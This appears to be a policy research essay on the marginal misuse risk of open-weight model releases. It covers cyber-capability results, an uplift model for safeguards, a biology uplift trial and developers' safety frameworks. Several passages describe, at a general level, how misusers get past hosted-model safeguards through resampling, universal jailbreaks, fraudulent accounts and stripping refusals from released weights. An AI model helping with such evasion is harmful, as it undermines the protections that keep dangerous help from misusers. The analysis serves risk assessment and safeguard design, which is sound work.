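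Kimi K3 completed the 20-hour simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models UK AISI and CAISI had tested completed it in six and seven. At those rates, a 90% chance of at least one success takes 22 attempts with Kimi K3 and two or three with the closed models. If each attempt cost $46, which is AISI's estimate for a run of the same length with GLM-5.2, the 22 would cost about $1,000. The figure of 22 is very rough, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.25% to 45%, so the number needed could be anywhere from 4 to about 900. The simulation had no active defenders.

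A low price per run makes it easier to compensate for a low success rate, but it doesn't help if every run stalls before the end. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus 4.5 run costs as much as 71 V4 Pro runs. On a task that V4 Pro completes 3.2% of the time, 71 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. On the simulated attack, however, V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a leading model for cyber tasks.

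Kimi K3 did worse at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The most serious outcome in the test was running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of 41 tasks, while the leading closed models averaged 20. This does not prove that the tasks are impossible for Kimi K3. If it had one attempt at each task and the same chance of success on all of them, that chance could still be as high as 7%.

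The lag therefore matters most for tasks that closed models have only recently become able to do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, also had strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment supports their conclusion. When a task is beyond every current open model, no number of attempts will complete it, but a misuser may be able to complete it by waiting a few months for the next release.

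## What follows for arguments about marginal risk?

How much harm the next open release makes possible depends on what misusers could already do without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

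1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

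They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though that did not make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Open models, some of which run on a phone, let non-experts make such images, and victims had already suffered documented harm.

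The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when the researchers knew of no one who had successfully misused an open model in this area. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models can now build working exploits for a current web browser, so the judgement needs to be reassessed.

The fourth step can use a guarded hosted model as the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such a model is safe, because API safeguards can fail. Resampling is one way they fail, which seems to support a simple argument for releasing weights.

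### The argument from resampling

The argument is that a determined misuser can already get the answer from a hosted model by trying repeatedly, so releasing the weights of a comparable model adds little risk.

The premise about hosted models is true of many of them, but the effort required varies widely. Britain's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and its experts needed anywhere from minutes to many hours. If a classifier consistently blocks the same requests, more attempts of the same kind don't help.

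How much a release adds to the risk of misuse depends on how much the misuser is willing and able to spend. In the invented example of a hosted model with a classifier and bans, raising the budget per request from $20.10 to $20,100 raises the chance of a usable answer from 8% to 93%. On a private copy with neither control, even the smaller budget gives a 95% chance. A release therefore improves a poor misuser's chances far more than a rich one's, which are already high. But on the hosted model, the rich misuser would also lose about 1,000 accounts, with some risk of exposure each time.

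How much the release adds also depends on how many answers the misuser wants. The table uses the same invented prices. The universal jailbreak costs $300 to find and raises the hosted model's chance of giving a usable answer to 0.5, but the provider patches it after every ten answers. The private copy costs $2.50 to alter and is as capable as the hosted model.

| Usable answers wanted | Hosted, no jailbreak | Hosted, universal jailbreak | Private copy |
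|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,010 | $340 | $2.52 |
| 600 (20 a day for 30 days) | $1.2 million | $42,000 | $14.50 |
| 100,000 | $201 million | $7 million | $2,000 |

The marginal risk argument works best when a misuser wants a single answer, such as one piece of malicious code. They can try several hosted services and need only the one with the weakest safeguards. If one service has neither a classifier nor bans, the answer costs about $1, and downloading a model saves nothing. Otherwise, a downloadable model might save a few hundred dollars, which matters only for people who would not have spent that much.

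For sustained use, the argument fails at its middle step, because getting one answer today doesn't guarantee another tomorrow. The 600 answers in the table take 60 jailbreaks and about 1,200 accounts, even at the lower hosted price, and the provider has a month to connect the accounts or notice the pattern. A private copy works equally well all month. The hosted price approaches the private one only if the provider neither patches jailbreaks nor bans anyone, in which case 600 answers cost about $420.

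For automated work at scale, the effect of releasing weights depends on whether a classifier can recognise the requests. If each request looks harmless, hosted services may already supply the answers in bulk, as they did for the companies that copied Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A release then offers misusers more privacy and perhaps a lower price. If a classifier can recognise the requests, getting 100,000 answers would use up about 200,000 accounts, so a release lets misusers do something that few of them could otherwise do. Work on this scale can also justify renting the hardware that the largest open models need.

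All of this assumes the released model is comparable to the hosted one. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so the relevant comparison is often with an older or cheaper hosted model, whose safeguards may be weaker.

### The argument in reverse

People also cite open models as a reason not to safeguard hosted ones. If a misuser can download a capable model and remove its refusals, safeguards on an equally capable hosted model seem to prevent nothing.

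*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines a similar argument, in which a developer weakens its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. It lists three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when the two models are equally capable: misusers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

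Someone who wants a single answer is the least likely to find and install an altered open model. A person who asks a familiar chatbot for dangerous help on impulse may never look for one, or may give up on installing it. Safeguards on the chatbot can stop that person, even though a better-informed misuser would use another model.

A misuser whose project lasts weeks has time to learn which models exist and how to run them. If an open model can do the work, safeguards on a hosted model prevent much less misuse. The reversed argument is therefore most convincing for sustained use, although the original argument fails there. The same is true of automated work at scale, because switching models takes little effort compared with the whole project.

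The third condition matters most when some steps of a project are much harder than others. A misuser could give most of the work to a private copy and send a hosted model only the steps that the copy can't manage. Safeguards on those few steps may stop the whole project. One such step is the most serious kind of exploit, which the leading closed models often achieved and Kimi K3 never did. These safeguards may help only until an open model catches up, but defenders can use those months to prepare.

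The two arguments become dangerous when combined. One is that releasing a model is harmless because hosted safeguards are already weak, and the other is that hosted safeguards are useless because released models are already available. If developers act on both, misuse gets easier through both routes, and each developer can cite the other route as the reason its own decision made no difference.

### Turning delay into an estimate of harm

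*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, contains a model for calculating how much harm a given amount of obstruction prevents. In its hypothetical example, a developer offers a hosted assistant, and a novice with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience spends more than two weeks on a project intended to cause large-scale harm.

Three curves give the chance that a project succeeds after time t: p_none(t) with no AI assistant, p_pre(t) with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post(t) with one that has them. Experts also estimate how long misusers are willing to persist, which the model represents as a probability density f(t). If there are M projects a year and each success causes damage D, the expected annual damage is

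R = M × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift from the guarded assistant is R calculated with p_post minus R calculated with p_none. (The paper's printed equation for the case with no assistant contains p_pre, but its definitions require p_none.)

Testing the safeguards supplies the link between the curves. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a misuser makes per day when nothing obstructs them, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the total extra time spent evading safeguards to get those r requests answered. Then

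p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A misuser who gets the same r answers makes the same progress but takes E(r) days longer. Safeguards reduce harm because some misusers lose patience before getting all r answers.

Suppose, for illustration, that p_none(t) = (t/1000)² and p_pre(t) = (t/300)², with t in days. Of 100 misusers, 60 will spend 30 days on a project, 30 will spend 60 days and 10 will spend 120 days. They make two requests per day of work, and the safeguards add half a day per request, so every project takes twice as long.

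| Situation | Success after 30 days | After 60 days | After 120 days | Expected successes per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.09% | 0.36% | 1.4% | 0.31 |
| Hosted assistant with safeguards | 0.25% | 1% | 4% | 0.85 |
| Same model with released weights | 0.87% | 3.7% | 15.5% | 3.19 |
| Hosted assistant without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 16% | 3.40 |

In the row for released weights, a misuser is assumed to spend two days obtaining and altering the model. Nothing blocks requests after that, so E(r) is two days whether r is 10 or 1,000. On the guarded service, E(r) grows with every request. Someone who needs fewer than four answers loses less time on the guarded service, but for longer projects, releasing the weights removes nearly all the protection that the safeguards gave.

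A universal jailbreak can also make E(r) nearly flat on a hosted service while it works. If the provider never patched it, releasing the weights would add little. If the provider patches each jailbreak soon after it appears, E(r) rises in steps. The argument from resampling therefore depends on how E(r) grows with the number of requests. Evidence that safeguards sometimes fail is not enough, because it may cover only the first few requests.

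Account bans are counted as extra time. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving testers' accounts open during the main test, because constant bans would slow the search for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. Instead, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace an account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester would have lost three accounts while getting ten requests answered, and each takes two days to replace, the developer adds six days to E(10).

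The imagined developer keeps testing after launch and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak removes all the protection, but the estimated risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a correction within a month is soon enough. A developer that has published the weights can't promise such a correction.

### Where the uplift model is weak

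Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They find it hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests. It suits harms that take weeks of interaction, because a faster one might be over before the developer could respond. If there are many routes to a harm, testers may struggle to assemble a set of requests that represents them all. Very cautious estimates can cause false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

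Some of the model's assumptions are particularly doubtful when a developer releases weights. It assumes the number of projects stays fixed, although more people might start one if a well-known unguarded AI model were available. It also assumes misusers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. This excludes agents that make thousands of requests on their own, and therefore most automated work at scale, where private copies offer the greatest saving.

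In E(r), the assistant and its safeguards also affect success only through time. E(r) therefore can't easily represent a misuser who gives up for fear that an identity check will lead to an arrest, or one who has plenty of time but can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Is there any uplift to begin with?

If p_pre is barely higher than p_none, neither safeguards nor releases matter much for that kind of harm. The best public evidence on novices in a laboratory is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers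 switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI increased success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate is far below the 11-fold gap between p_pre and p_none in the invented example.

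AI did help people get started. Those who had it were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Participants sent 23 prompts a day on average, and on the one task where the researchers tested this, heavier users were not significantly more successful. We would expect this if novices could ask as often as they liked but could not recognise the right answer. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

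The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone attempting real misuse would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models and users' skill with them are improving.

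The result also applies only to novices doing laboratory work. It is no evidence about trained biologists and little evidence about cyberattacks, where a program can check each attempt. For faked sexual images, the harm to victims already shows that uplift exists. A single judgment about the marginal risk of open models would hide these differences.

### Marginal compared with what?

In the invented example, releasing the weights leads to 3.19 expected successes per 100 projects. Compared with a world without AI, the release adds 2.89. Compared with a guarded hosted model of equal ability, it adds 2.34. If an equally capable open model is already available and misusers know about it, the release adds almost nothing. The expected number of successes after release is the same in all three comparisons, so a developer that reports only the marginal risk can choose among three very different figures.

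Each baseline suits a different question. Comparing a model with no AI measures how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. Comparing it with guarded hosted models measures how much danger removing the safeguards adds, provided the analyst measures how well those safeguards work. Comparing it with existing open models measures how much danger one developer could prevent by withholding another open model.

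*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that AI developers use many baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. A principle in European transport regulation also sets a relative standard, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. American aviation rules, by contrast, set an absolute limit. Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, regardless of how safe existing aircraft are.

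### How small steps add up

A baseline that includes the latest models changes with each new release. Suppose each release raises the risk by 10%, which its developer considers small. After 24 releases, the risk is almost ten times as high. In the example, expected successes would rise from 0.31 per 100 projects to about 3.0, close to the figure for the released model, even though no single release raised the risk by more than 10%.

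*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises the objection that, when the baseline includes existing AI, every model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues and Williams and colleagues both compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

A blunter version appears in the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, which argues that the concept has become an excuse for unacceptable risks. According to the post, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total, because there are only three to ten leading developers. A commenter disagreed and gave the example of three developers that each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same disaster. The total risk would be 99.2%, and removing one developer would reduce it only to 96%. Each developer's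 marginal contribution would be 3.2 percentage points, or about a thirtieth of the total.

Defenders of marginal-risk arguments can accept all these calculations. A developer controls only its own release, and if an equally dangerous model is already available, withholding another prevents little harm. Giving up the benefits of release may then seem pointless.

That reply is sound for an individual decision if the existing model is as capable and as easy to use, but it does not make the total risk acceptable. If every developer's contribution is small because the others have already acted, only a joint limit, set by agreement or by a regulator, can bring the total down. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high. Tse and colleagues similarly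 advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

### A permanent decision and a temporary weakness

Comparing a release with a hosted model at one moment can mislead, because the provider can later repair the hosted model. Suppose a universal jailbreak removes all protection from a hosted service for one month. During that month, releasing equivalent weights adds almost no risk. Once the provider patches the jailbreak, the release adds 2.34 expected successes for every 100 projects. At 100 projects a year, that is about 4.5 additional expected successes over the next 23 months.

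The calculation changes if someone else would soon have released an equally capable model. Releasing six months before a rival brings the danger forward by six months, which adds about 1.2 expected successes in the example. A developer may be fairly sure that a rival will release a similar model but be wrong about when. If the developer waits, it can still release its model after the rival does, but it can't take back a model it has already released.

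Staged release partly addresses the problem. A head start like the one vetted security partners had with GLM-5.3 lets defenders find and fix some weaknesses before wider release, and gives the developer time to find out if it underestimated the risk.

### Counting the benefits

Kapoor and colleagues point out that their six steps are not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because the steps don't weigh the risks against the benefits. Those benefits can be large. Organisations can run open models on sensitive data without sending the data to a developer, and can adapt the models to languages and professions that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can run open models on their own systems to look for flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few providers.

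Open weights also benefit researchers. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and researchers can use a downloaded copy to check earlier results after a company retires its hosted version. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some studies also require the training data, such as those that trace a model's bias to its source.

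In the uplift model, better defences may reduce the damage D from each success, or lower the chance of success both with and without AI. In the example, a released model that causes 3.19 successes would do no more total damage than the guarded one if defenders used it to cut the damage per success by about 73%. Tse and colleagues caution that the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than misusers can exploit new capabilities.

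The benefits of releasing a model should be measured against the same baseline as the risks. If an equally good open model already exists, releasing another adds little risk but may also add little benefit for researchers and defenders. A developer biases the comparison in its own favour if it measures risks against existing open models but benefits against a world with no open models.

### What developers' own rules allow

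Williams and colleagues found that thirteen developers had published frameworks for assessing and controlling severe risks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the relevant rules as they stood then.

| Developer | How other models could affect its decision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might reduce its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. |
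| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that a competitor had released a highly capable system without comparable ones, subject to several conditions. |
| Google DeepMind | It could lower the security level for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
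| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It considered help beyond what public research and existing tools offered, which might include other models. |

The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets the most detailed conditions of the six. According to Williams and colleagues, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but they would still let the least careful developer lower the others' standards.

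It can be difficult for a developer to confirm that a competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, because companies may exaggerate what their models can do or not disclose some of their safeguards. Open weights make part of this easier, because anyone can test the model and try removing its refusals. Even then, the developer has to find out whether misusers know about the open model and can run it.

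Meta's rule sets an especially demanding test. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, the catastrophe could occur without one of them, because the other would be available, so neither model would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five employers' mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each employer could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.

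*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework with an almost identical threshold. The developer promises to stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk, but weighs risks against benefits for any model below that level. A strict test of uniqueness therefore places more releases below the critical level, where the developer can take benefits into account.

Developers also revise these rules. *Silent Revision* (2026) records that one developer changed its response to a "high" risk from not releasing the model to deploying it with safeguards, and disclosed the change in its log. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks differ in how they define risk levels, how often they require tests and how large a safety margin they leave. Two developers could therefore measure the same marginal risk and make different decisions.

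Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models recommends lower capability thresholds for releasing weights than for hosting a model, because a release reaches every kind of misuser at once and the developer can't exclude anyone afterwards. It also recommends the most intensive evaluation for models ahead of the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it.

Comparing an open model only with the closed frontier can understate its marginal risk. A model can be well behind the best hosted systems and still be the most capable one that anyone can run without safeguards. Calling its marginal risk low assumes that misusers can already get comparable help from the hosted systems, and that assumption fails for sustained use. Comparing the release with the best existing open model as well would show how much it adds to what people can do without safeguards.

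The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Williams and colleagues read its Commitment 6, on security, as allowing developers to take existing open models into account. It is less clear whether developers may do the same for safety measures, which Commitment 5 covers.

There is a good reason to treat security measures and safeguards on a hosted service differently. Security measures mainly protect a model's weights from theft. If equally capable weights are already free to download, a thief gains little, because they could run either copy privately and remove its safeguards. Weakening the safeguards on a hosted service, however, also helps people who would never have found, installed or altered an open model.
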